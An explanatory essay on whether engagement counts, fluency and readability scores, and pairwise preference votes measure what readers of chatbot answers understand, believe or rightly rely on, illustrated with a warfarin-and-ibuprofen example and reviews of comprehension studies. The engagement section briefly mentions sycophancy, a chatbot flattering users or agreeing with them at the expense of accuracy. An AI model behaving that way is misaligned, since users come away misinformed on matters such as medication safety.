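# Engagement, fluency and preference rankings as measures of what people understand and trust in AI outputs

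## What do these metrics record, and what are they taken to show?

Companies that build AI chatbots and researchers who study them want to know whether the answers help people. Measuring this directly is slow because someone has to question readers after they finish an answer or follow them to see what they do with it. Much evaluation therefore relies on proxy metrics, which are easy to record and stand in for something hard to measure. Three kinds are common for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engagement metrics count how much people use a system, fluency scores rate how well its text reads, and pairwise preferences record which of two answers people choose. Evaluators often take high numbers on any of these as a sign that people understood what they read or were right to trust it.

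### What each family records

Engagement means use that leaves a record. A chatbot's servers store events, each with a time: a message arrives, a user opens a link, closes the window, comes back on Thursday. Analysts turn these into session lengths, messages per conversation or the share of users who return within a week. They usually read them alongside user approval, an explicit rating such as a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the maker of ChatGPT tries out a new version on a small number of users: staff look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all in aggregate. (Sycophancy is a system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.)

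Agents, systems that carry out jobs such as writing and running code over many steps, produce more kinds of event. In 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models from public use of its website, launched a ranking of agents based on five signals. Three come from the user: whether they click approve or disapprove on a task, whether their messages contain more praise than complaint, and whether they accept the agent's fix after correcting it. The other two come from the machine the agent works on: how many commands the agent needs to recover from an error, and whether it calls a tool that does not exist. Arena calls the approve click "confirmed success", but users can approve work that is wrong, such as a spreadsheet with a formula error they cannot spot.

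Fluency scores describe a text and need no user. Text fluency is how well-formed and natural the writing is, and either human raters or software can score it. A readability formula is cruder because it uses only surface features such as sentence length and word length. Changing "ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" to "ibuprofen lowers the risk of bleeding" does not change the score, because the two verbs have the same number of letters and syllables. Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to take in. It describes the reader's experience, so a pharmacist and a patient can differ on it when reading the same leaflet.

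A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two answers is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known source of such judgements, a public website that grew into the company Arena. A visitor types any question, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they could not get a large crowd to follow one marking scheme. Arena now asks visitors, in *How It Works*, to decide "which answer best fits your needs", so each voter chooses the criteria.

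A single preference vote records only which of two answers a person chose. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) defines it as a variable Y that equals 1 if the person prefers model B and 0 if they prefer model A. The quantity of interest is p, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers B. The paper deliberately discards ties to give evaluators the best possible chance of detecting a difference. If 1,000 people compare two answers, and 900 call it a tie, 60 choose B and 40 choose A, then p without the ties is 0.6, the same as if 600 people had chosen B and 400 had chosen A. A statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, then turns many votes into one score per system.

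Y also doesn't record why people voted as they did. One voter may pick an answer for its thoroughness, another for its kind tone, and a third because they know it is right, but Y is 1 for all three. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on medical uses of AI, objects to pairwise voting because it combines many criteria into one forced choice, so a clear and confident answer can win even when it is less accurate or less safe.

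### Comprehension, belief, trust and reliance

In a hypothetical case, a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a sore back and asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the usual advice is to avoid it unless a doctor has agreed. One version of the chatbot gives her a long, polished answer with a friendly opening, a section on each medicine, a table of doses and, near the end, the conclusion that a short course is fine with food. Another version gives her the usual advice and the reason for it in two plain sentences.

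Comprehension is what a reader can correctly recall, infer or apply after reading. A comprehension test might check, for example, whether a reader who got the short answer can say what the danger is, and whether she would notice that a cold remedy containing ibuprofen falls under the same warning.

Belief is what she thinks is true afterwards and how confident she is of it. She may fully understand the short answer and still not believe it, because she took both medicines last winter and nothing happened.

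*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. It uses a standard definition, on which to trust an agent is to expect that it will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. The one in this paper asks readers of research abstracts whether they agree with statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy." It also includes the statement "The abstract allows readers to grasp the essence of the research." A reader who agrees with this is giving an opinion about understanding, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the reader understood the research, though nobody has tested that.

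Reliance is behaviour, such as whether the patient takes the tablets on the chatbot's advice. It does not always match trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and the patient may be in that position if the pharmacy is shut until Monday. She may also think highly of the chatbot and still ring her doctor. Some researchers call acting on advice "demonstrated trust", which makes such cases hard to describe because it uses the same word for an attitude and an action.

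Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Taking the ibuprofen because the long answer allowed it is over-reliance, and ignoring the short answer is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis add two cautions for anyone working from logs. First, someone who always follows a very accurate system will do well, but this shows only compliance, not an ability to tell good advice from bad. Second, a person's agreement with a system doesn't show that the system influenced them. If our patient had already decided against ibuprofen, we can't infer from the untaken tablets that the chatbot had any effect.

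Here is what the proxies might log for her, with every entry made up for the illustration.

| Proxy | Long, polished answer | Short, plain answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the page | Four minutes | Twenty seconds | Whether she was studying, confused or making tea |
| Messages | One follow-up, about the dose | None | Whether silence means she was satisfied or went to ask someone else |
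| Return visit | Next day | Two weeks later | Whether this answer had anything to do with it |
| Thumbs-up | Yes | No rating | Whether she was rating accuracy, effort or tone |
| Text fluency, out of 5 | 5 | 4 | Whether the conclusion is true, and anything about her |
| Readability formula | Harder | Easier | Whether she could apply the advice to a cold remedy |
| Pairwise vote, from another person who sees both | Wins | Loses | The voter's reasons, and what the voter would have believed after seeing one answer alone |

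The dangerous answer comes out ahead on most rows, but the numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often this happens. The table does show that the long answer could have reached the right conclusion without changing any entry in its column. In the last row, a voter sees two answers that contradict each other and so has a warning that one of them is wrong, but the woman at home sees only one answer and gets no such warning.

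Researchers who work from saved conversations face the same limit. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sort users' replies into accepting, checking and challenging, and they count a reply as accepting when the user carries on without a visible check or objection. They add that chat records show what people say next, but mostly not what they privately believe or later decide. A user who opens another tab, looks up the interaction on a hospital's website and then returns to ask about something else may well look like one who accepted the answer.

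### Why evaluators use proxies

The most obvious reason for using proxies is that they cost less than testing comprehension. A comprehension test needs questions written for the particular text, readers willing to take it and someone to mark it. Clicks and return visits are a by-product of ordinary use, and software can score the fluency of a million answers overnight. Proxies are also fast. A company that releases a new version on Monday has usage figures on Tuesday. They also reach a scale that no laboratory study approaches. Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. By June 2026, Arena (2026) reported a total of more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

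Cost cannot be the whole explanation, because tests with an answer key are also cheap and easy to repeat, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge. They object that the questions are closed, that a fixed set of questions can leak into models' training data, and that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard or impossible to establish. A wedding toast or a letter to an estranged brother has no answer key, so the judgement of the person who asked for it may be the best evidence available.

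The general case for using these metrics as proxies is that people tend to return to, read and choose what serves them. Users know things that an outside examiner does not, such as what they wanted, how much they already understood and what they had tried before. They also find out whether the output worked. Code that does not run and recipes that fail will drive users away over a few weeks, so return visits can reflect consequences that a quiz straight after reading would miss. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns because they show that the product is useful enough to come back to. Even fluency can serve as a proxy, at least at the low end, since nobody can learn much from a text they cannot parse.

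I think this case is a good one wherever people find out whether an answer served them.

A programmer finds out within minutes that a chatbot's code fails. But a woman on warfarin who takes tablets that a chatbot wrongly told her were safe may come to no harm and conclude that the advice was good. If she does bleed three weeks later, she may never connect it with the chatbot. Averaging the votes of many users evens out individual quirks, but it doesn't remove an error that most of them can't detect.

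The same engagement figure can be a good or a bad sign. OpenAI's statement adds that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked", so a long session may mean a rich conversation or a failure to get to the point. Return visits are ambiguous too, because people may come back for real value or from compulsion, and the visit alone doesn't show which. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks for Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value and not from compulsion.

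### Validity for a use

Psychologists and educators have long dealt with this sort of problem in exams and personality tests. Their common reference, the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME), treats validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. On that view, calling a test valid is meaningless without specifying the interpretation and use. A preference vote may be a sound measure of preference but a poor measure of understanding, even if it was collected properly.

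To use the vote as a measure of understanding, an evaluator would have to defend several assumptions. One is that voters read both answers, understood them, and chose the one they understood better for that reason, not for its length or warmth. Another is that people who later use the winning model on its own will also understand its answers better. Each assumption can be tested and may be true in a given setting, but the vote count alone doesn't establish any of them.

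*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways a measure can fail to capture what it is meant to. It may cover too little, as when a trial of an AI tool tests only the part of a skill that the tool makes easier. It may also include something irrelevant, as when fluent or wordy text raises a score without any gain in skill. A thumbs-up for the long answer about warfarin could have both problems, because it doesn't measure what the woman can now recall and may be due in large part to the neat table of doses.

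In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it and the individual measurements. They argue that people in machine learning tend to jump from the broad concept straight to the instrument. For the medicines question, the broad concept is understanding. An explicit definition might be that the reader can state the danger, give the reason and recognise another product to which it applies. The instrument would then be three questions, and a score of two out of three would be a measurement. If nobody writes the definition before collecting data, a click on the thumb can come to count as understanding without anybody having decided that it should.

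People often conflate three claims about an answer: that users liked it, that it was correct, and that they understood it. Each needs different evidence. Asking her or watching what she chooses can show whether she liked it. Whether it was correct depends on facts about warfarin and ibuprofen, which a pharmacist could check without meeting her. Testing whether she understood it requires comparing what the answer said with what she can now do with it. She might like a correct answer but miss the warning in its fourth paragraph, or fully understand the two blunt sentences and resent them. The worst case is that the long answer is wrong and she reads it carefully, likes it and fully understands it, because she then takes the tablets. If she had skimmed it and been left unsure, she might have called the pharmacist.

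## How are understanding, belief and reliance measured directly?

To find out whether the patient on warfarin understood her chatbot's answer, a researcher has to give her a task she could fail. Such tasks are criterion measures, which are more direct measurements that evaluators can use to check a proxy. Each measures only some kinds of understanding.

### Tests of comprehension

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest tasks to mark. One might ask whether taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of clots, bleeding, deafness or none of these. Every reader gets the same options and software can mark the answers, but the score includes lucky guesses. If a reader knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses blindly at the rest, her expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60%. The score also includes what she knew beforehand. A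 nurse could get full marks without reading the chatbot's answer, so careful experimenters give the same questions to a second group who have not read it and compare the two groups' scores.

Badly chosen questions are harder to correct for. A question about the dose in the second row of the table would favour readers of the long answer, even if none of them could say what the danger was. Implausible wrong options make a question too easy, and even plausible ones can suggest bleeding to a reader who would never have thought of it herself.

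In a free recall test, the reader writes down everything she remembers without seeing any answer options, and a marker counts how many of the text's main points appear. Guessing rarely helps, but she can score points by repeating wording she doesn't understand. For example, she could write "NSAIDs increase bleeding risk in patients on anticoagulants" without knowing that ibuprofen is an NSAID or that warfarin is an anticoagulant. Psychologists who study reading distinguish memory for words and single statements from the situation model, which is the reader's picture of what the text describes, combined with what she already knew. A test straight after reading can reward memory for the wording alone. Testing the next day makes this less likely because people forget wording faster than gist, but some participants will not come back. Free recall also underestimates the understanding of people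 who grasped the point but write very little.

Doctors and nurses often ask patients to explain in their own words what they are going to do and why. This shows whether the patient can connect the advice to the reason for it, and the listener can ask about anything vague. Marking the explanations takes judgement, though, so researchers usually need two markers and a check on how often they agree. Articulate people also have an advantage unrelated to how well they understood.

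Asking about a new case is the most direct way to probe the situation model. To turn down the cold remedy containing ibuprofen, the patient has to apply the rule to a product that the chatbot never mentioned. If she accepts it, the researcher still has to find out why, because she may know the rule but not have read the box. The test also gets harder as the new case moves further from the original. Another brand of ibuprofen is easy, but naproxen, a different drug with the same danger, may require knowledge that the chatbot's answer did not supply.

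All these tasks concern the content of one answer. Someone who uses a chatbot every week also needs some idea of how it behaves. Researchers can test this by asking her to predict whether it will get the next question right, or whether its advice would change if she mentioned a stomach ulcer. They then run the system and compare the results with her predictions. If the system is right 90% of the time, a person who always predicts success will score 90% with no insight, so her score is informative only when compared with that baseline. This test also doesn't measure whether she understands the subject, since she could learn that the chatbot is poor on drug interactions and still know nothing about warfarin.

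### Belief before and after reading

To measure belief, an experimenter can ask the patient how likely a statement is to be true, before and after she reads the answer. Suppose the statement is "a short course of ibuprofen is safe for me", which is false in her case, and the long answer moves her estimate from 50% to 80%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and hers rises from 0.25 to 0.64. An evaluator who recorded only that she became more confident might have counted this as a success.

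Asking people a question before they read a text can affect how they answer it afterwards, because the question tells them what to look for and some people stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing at random who reads the text and asking everybody once, afterwards. They then learn the average effect of reading but not which people changed their minds.

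### Reliance in 100 decisions

When a decision is a number, researchers can measure reliance by the weight of advice, which Akpinar and colleagues mention among the behavioural measures of trust. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who expects a repair to cost £400, hears £600 from a chatbot and settles on £550 has a weight of advice of 150/200, or 0.75. This measures how much the advice influenced them, but judging whether it improved their estimate requires knowing the repair's actual cost.

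For choices between two options, a table is enough to show how people rely on advice. In this invented example, people make 100 decisions with advice from a system that is right 70 times. Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right one.

| | Advice correct | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | 49 | 21 (over-reliance) | 70 |
| Person rejects it | 21 (under-reliance) | 9 | 30 |
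| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

People followed the system's recommendations 70% of the time, which matched its accuracy, but they did not distinguish good advice from bad. They followed 49 of the 70 correct recommendations and 21 of the 30 wrong ones, which is 70% in both cases. They made the right decision 58 times, by following those 49 correct recommendations and rejecting 9 wrong ones. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right 70 times.

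Another group could follow all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice. Its overall rate would also be 70%, and it would be right 100 times. A group that followed all 30 wrong recommendations and 40 correct ones would have the same rate but be right only 40 times. An overall rate of 70% is therefore compatible with anywhere from 40 to 100 good decisions. Researchers need separate rates for correct and wrong advice, which they can calculate only if they know which advice was wrong. They usually know this in an experiment, because they have an answer key or planted the errors themselves, but in ordinary use often nobody does.

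The table also doesn't show whether the advice influenced anyone, a problem that Raees and Papangelis raised about usage logs. If people had already settled on the right option in 35 of those 49 cases, the system could have helped in at most 14. Experimenters can check this by asking participants for a decision before showing them the advice, but that makes the task less like ordinary life, where many people go to a chatbot before they have formed a view.

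### Why asking people whether they understood is not enough

Asking people "Did you understand this?" after every answer would take much less work than testing them. Psychologists have studied how accurately people can answer that question since the 1980s, and call the monitoring of one's own understanding metacomprehension. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes the usual experiment. Participants read several texts and rate how well they understood each one, for example on a five-point scale. They then take a test on every text, and the researcher calculates how closely each person's ratings follow their scores.

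Learners' judgments of how well they understand texts match their actual comprehension only loosely. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies covering 145 separate groups of learners and found an average correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports a similar typical result of 0.25 to 0.27 on a measure called gamma.

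Gamma measures how well a reader's ratings of texts match the order of her test scores on them. It uses only the pairs of texts on which both her ratings and her scores differ. If her ratings put C of these pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order, gamma is (C − D)/(C + D). A gamma of 0.27 means that she orders about 64 pairs in 100 correctly, compared with 50 by chance. Her ratings carry some information, but an evaluator who used them to pick the clearer of two texts would be wrong more than a third of the time.

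These correlations measure only whether a reader can tell which texts she understood better. A reader who rates her understanding of every text two points too high can still have a perfect correlation. To detect general overconfidence, researchers have to compare average ratings with average scores.

One reason for the weak match is that people judge their understanding by the wrong signs. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede found in *The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy* that when readers did not know what kind of test was coming, their judgements predicted their memory for a text better than their ability to draw inferences from it. They take remembering much of the text as a sign that they understand it. Ability does not seem to make such judgements more accurate. A meta-analysis in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, with 2,406 participants, found that better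 learners were slightly worse at telling what they had learned from what they had not.

People's judgements of their own understanding can become much more accurate. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* reports work in which adults wrote down a few keywords for each text some time after reading it, before rating how well they understood it. Their ratings reached a gamma of about 0.70, which means they put about 85 in 100 pairs of texts in the right order. The delay matters because readers have forgotten much of the wording by then and have to rely on the gist. But waiting and collecting keywords takes away most of the time and effort saved by asking for ratings, so an evaluator might as well mark the keywords.

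Another line of research measures how people revise their ratings of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) had participants rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things, such as zips and can openers, work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings had dropped. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. A later calculation from two of their studies put the effect at 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate size.

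The illusion is strongest for mechanisms. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) recounts that in the original experiments it was much smaller for facts and stories and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the illusion arises partly because people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. A patient who says she understands the advice about ibuprofen may mean only that she knows what to do. That might be all she needs, but an evaluator who wanted to know whether she understood the reason for the advice would misread her answer.

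*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) gives reason for caution about the size of the illusion. In its second experiment, some participants explained one of six devices while others copied out a description of a bedroom. Among those who explained a device, the average rating fell from 3.47 to 3.11 for that device and from 3.47 to 3.03 for the five they had not explained. Ratings also fell among those who copied the description, from 3.56 to 3.37. About half the drop therefore occurred without any explaining, perhaps because people are more modest the second time they answer. The rest seems to reflect a general loss of confidence more than the discovery of a particular gap in understanding.

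Both ratings in such experiments are also opinions, so a marked test is needed to show which is closer to the truth. An international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, comes closer to this. More than 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% could pick out both the accepted definition and the accepted explanation, each from three options. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives a reason to expect a gap between felt and actual understanding with chatbots in particular, because people may feel that they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

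### Do messages that seem persuasive persuade?

Designers of health campaigns use a similar shortcut to measure belief. They show people several draft anti-smoking advertisements, ask which seems most convincing, and run the winner. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe checked this practice in a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages for which studies had measured both the ratings and the actual effects on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The message people rated more persuasive was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance.

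*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for measurement error. Defenders of the ratings could cite this correlation, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the hit rate, because it was measured across people and the hit rate was measured across messages.

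Suppose three smokers rate the persuasiveness of advert A at 5, 7 and 9, then score 4, 6 and 8 for their resolve to quit. Three others rate advert B at 4, 6 and 8, then score 5, 7 and 9 for resolve. Across the six smokers, ratings and resolve have a correlation of 0.83. But advert A has the higher average rating (7 against 6) and advert B has the higher average resolve (7 against 6), so a designer who relied on the ratings would run the less effective advert. In O'Keefe's review, the average correlation at the level of messages was about −0.05 across 35 studies.

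O'Keefe later offered an explanation for the correlation, across people, between finding anti-smoking adverts convincing and quitting. A smoker who has already set a date to quit finds the adverts convincing and then quits, while a smoker determined to continue finds them stupid and keeps smoking. This would happen even if the adverts had no effect on either of them. Similarly, if chatbot users who rate answers highly also do well on a comprehension test, they may simply have known the subject already.

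The metacomprehension correlation of 0.24 is for individual readers comparing texts, but a company usually averages ratings from thousands of readers. Those averages might still rank texts usefully, unless most readers make the same mistake, such as assuming that a text is clear because it is easy to read.

Asking people about their own attitudes or intentions is as easy as asking what they think of a message, and is a much better guide to how well the message works. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results within 317 studies, covering 22 ways of varying a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was strikingly similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. So a designer who cannot wait to see who quits smoking can show each advert to a separate group and ask people what they now think of smoking or intend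 to do about it. For a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen, the equivalent would be to ask readers whether they would take the tablets, though results from health campaigns may not carry over unchanged.

### Effects of testing, and of paying people to take tests

Direct measures can alter what they measure. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?*, a meta-analysis, found that asking people to judge how well they had learned something improved their memory by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The effect was larger for related pairs of words (0.44) and slightly negative for unrelated pairs (−0.09), and there were signs that studies finding an improvement were more likely to be published. With whole texts, Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) found that judging one's understanding mostly made no difference to comprehension, but people who had to retrieve the content before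 judging it learned much more.

Free recall and explaining back both require that kind of retrieval. If a researcher tests the patient on Monday and again a week later, the second result reflects what she learned from both the answer and Monday's test. Using different people for the early and late tests avoids this but requires twice as many of them. Even one test can change how people read if they know it is coming, because they may reread a paragraph they would have skimmed at home.

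Many studies test paid online workers, so researchers have to check for inattention. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 complete responses from such workers but kept only 459 for their stricter analyses. They excluded people who failed an attention question or whose completion times fell outside the middle half. The time rule would remove about half the responses however careful people were, so the number excluded doesn't show how many people were careless. But the results do depend a good deal on the researchers' rules for excluding data.

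Screening workers for attention does not give them a personal stake in the answers. Guo and colleagues paid a dollar for each pair of texts, and a worker who doesn't take warfarin loses nothing by getting a question about it wrong. A patient who takes warfarin might read the same text far more carefully, or might be too frightened by the word "bleeding" to take in the rest.

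## Do fluency and readability scores predict what readers understand?

Evaluators who lack the resources to recruit readers, write questions and weed out careless answers can have software score the text instead. This is standard practice for AI systems that summarise research in plain language. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) surveyed 18 papers on such systems and found that the most popular readability measure was the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, a formula from 1975.

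### How the scores work

The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a reader must have reached to cope with a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin" has 11 words and 19 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 11 + 11.8 × 19/11 − 15.59, or about 9.1, the level of a pupil aged 14 or 15. The same words in reverse order, "Warfarin take who people in bleeding of risk the raises ibuprofen", also score 9.1. The formula could capture the effort of decoding long words and keeping track of long sentences, but it has no term for grammar or meaning.

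Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it, and multiplying these gives p, the probability of the whole text. For a text of n words:

perplexity = p^(−1/n)

If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, then p is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The text is as hard to predict as one where each word is picked at random from four options. The reversed sentence about warfarin would have a much higher perplexity than the original. People read predictable words faster, so perplexity could reflect how smoothly they read a text. But low perplexity doesn't show that a text is true, because a common misconception can be more predictable than an unfamiliar fact.

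BLEU and ROUGE measure how much a text overlaps with a reference text, usually one written by a person. BLEU is based on the share of the new text's words and short phrases that appear in the reference, with a penalty for texts that are too short. ROUGE is based on the share of the reference's words and phrases that appear in the new text. Suppose the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin". The dangerous sentence "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin" contains five of its six words, so its ROUGE score for single words is 0.83. The sound advice "Avoid this painkiller while on your blood thinner" shares no words with the reference and scores 0. At best, a high score on either metric means that the new text covers the same content as a plain reference in similarly plain words, which is only indirect evidence that it is easy to read.

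QAEval also needs a reference text but depends less on exact wording. It generates questions and answers from the reference, then checks whether a question-answering model can find the right answers in the new text. This could measure whether the new text contains the information a reader needs.

### Eye movements and ratings of ease

Researchers chose the numbers in the traditional formulas by regression on people's scores in comprehension tests (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025, *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*). Long words also tend to be rare, and long sentences tend to have more complicated grammar, so such a formula should give a tax code a harder rating than a children's story.

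Two chatbot answers to the same question share a subject and differ only in the writing, so choosing between them requires a finer distinction. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested this case with 638 adults, who read paragraphs from *Guardian* news articles while a camera tracked their eyes. Language teachers had simplified each of the 162 paragraphs, and each participant read 27 in the original version and 27 in the simplified one. The researchers measured how long people looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often their eyes moved back. They then checked whether the paragraphs whose readability scores improved most after simplification also showed the largest gains in reading ease on these measures.

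The six traditional formulas, two commercial systems that US schools use and ratings from six large language models, including GPT-5, were mostly poor predictors of how eye movements changed between versions of a text. Their correlations with the change were low, and many were not significant. Simple properties of the words did better, surprisal most of all, which is closely related to perplexity. Perplexity also did well on whole paragraphs. The traditional formulas looked better when the researchers correlated each text's score with how people read it, without comparing versions. This suggests that the formulas partly measure how difficult the subject is. For example, an article about monetary policy will contain long words even if it explains them well.

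Comparisons with people's ratings give similar results for the formulas but more favorable ones for the language models. Cachola and colleagues tested eight formulas on 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers. Readers had already rated the summaries for ease on a five-point scale. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of only 0.16 with the average ratings, and the best formula, Dale-Chall, which looks for unfamiliar words, reached 0.37. Readers found one summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, fairly easy, at 4.05 out of 5, but most formulas put it at college level or above. The summary contains long medical terms but also explains the syndrome as "a very serious lung disease", and the formulas don't account for explanations.

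When Cachola and colleagues asked language models to rate the same summaries, Llama 3.3 70B did best, with a correlation of 0.56. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports the same pattern across five datasets, where model-based metrics beat older ones by up to 0.24 and the highest correlation was 0.73. But Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the models that predicted eye movements poorly. Its ratings may reflect which texts people call easy more than which texts they read easily. Neither people's ratings nor their eye movements test comprehension, and readers' judgements of their own understanding are only a weak guide to it.

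### Fifty abstracts and seven summaries of each

Guo and colleagues compared scores, ratings and comprehension in one experiment. They took 50 abstracts from biomedical journals, each with a plain-language summary written by a person, and had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, write six more summaries of each. They instructed it to make one summary simple, one informative, one coherent and one faithful to the source. They gave it all four instructions for the fifth summary and none of them for the sixth.

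Guo and colleagues used 150 online workers in the United States as readers, excluding anyone with medical training or graduate-level biology. Workers read a summary without being told where it came from, then answered three multiple-choice questions about why the scientists did the study, how they did it and what they found. The workers also rated how simple and coherent the summary was. The summary then disappeared, and they wrote down as much as they could remember. Finally, they saw the summary again beside the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was, and whether it added useful background.

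All six kinds of AI summary had significantly better readability scores than the human summaries on Flesch-Kincaid and two similar formulas. The human summaries' scores did not differ significantly from those of the technical abstracts. Readers, however, rated the seven versions similarly. The only significant difference was that they rated the AI summaries meant to be informative lower for background than the human ones. The summaries GPT-4 wrote when told to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity, but the difference was not significant.

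Readers still answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. An evaluator who relied on the formulas would have picked the summaries that readers understood less well, and one who relied on the ratings would have concluded that there was little difference between the two.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Recall did not differ significantly, and was slightly higher for some of the AI versions. The human summaries were also the shortest, so readers had less text to search for the answers, which may have helped them more than clearer prose did. Another AI model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, and the researchers reviewed them. If Llama 3 wrote them from the human summaries, they would cover what those summaries contained, but Guo and colleagues do not make clear whether it did.

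The team then tested which ratings and metrics predicted how well readers answered the questions. They relied on the 459 responses, 34% of the 1,346 complete ones, that passed their strict checks on attention and speed. The table shows selected results for those responses and for all 1,346. Each number is the change in a reader's question score (on a 0-to-1 scale) associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating or metric. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

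| Rating or metric | Strict subset (459) | All complete responses (1,346) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' rating of faithfulness | 0.048* | 0.040* |
| Readers' rating of simplicity | 0.037* | 0.034* |
| QAEval | 0.039* | 0.040* |
| Coherence, judged sentence by sentence | 0.032 | 0.034* |
| ROUGE | −0.001 | 0.017* |
| BLEU | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Perplexity | 0.014 | 0.001 |

In the strict subset, QAEval was the only one of ten automatic metrics that significantly predicted comprehension. With all the responses included, five did, among them QAEval, ROUGE and two measures of coherence. Coherence was close to significant in the strict subset, while BLEU and perplexity were not significant in either analysis. QAEval's success makes sense because the software, like the readers, had to find answers in the summary, and neither could find a fact that GPT-4 had left out.

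All five kinds of reader rating modestly predicted comprehension in both analyses. With three questions per summary, an effect of 0.037 to 0.048 amounts to one more correct answer for every seven to nine summaries. This is compatible with the finding that average ratings failed to separate human from AI text, because a worker who followed a particular summary well could rate it highly and answer correctly even if both kinds of text had the same average rating. The ratings therefore give some indication of how well an individual reader understood a summary, but they didn't show which kind of summary people understood better.

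### Where simpler AI text helped

Google researchers ran a much larger experiment, and its results favour AI simplification. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, recruited 4,563 people and used 31 excerpts from medical papers, contracts, financial guidance, literature and other texts that non-experts might find difficult. Google's Gemini model rewrote each excerpt in simpler language while trying to keep all the information. The researchers randomly assigned people to read the original, the rewrite or both, then asked them two multiple-choice questions about each excerpt. The question writers had not seen the rewrites, so they could not tailor the questions to them.

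Readers of the originals got 44.3% of the questions right and readers of the rewrites got 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Each question had five options, so corrected for guessing, these scores correspond to knowing about 30% and 35% of the answers. The gain was similar when people had to answer without looking back at the text.

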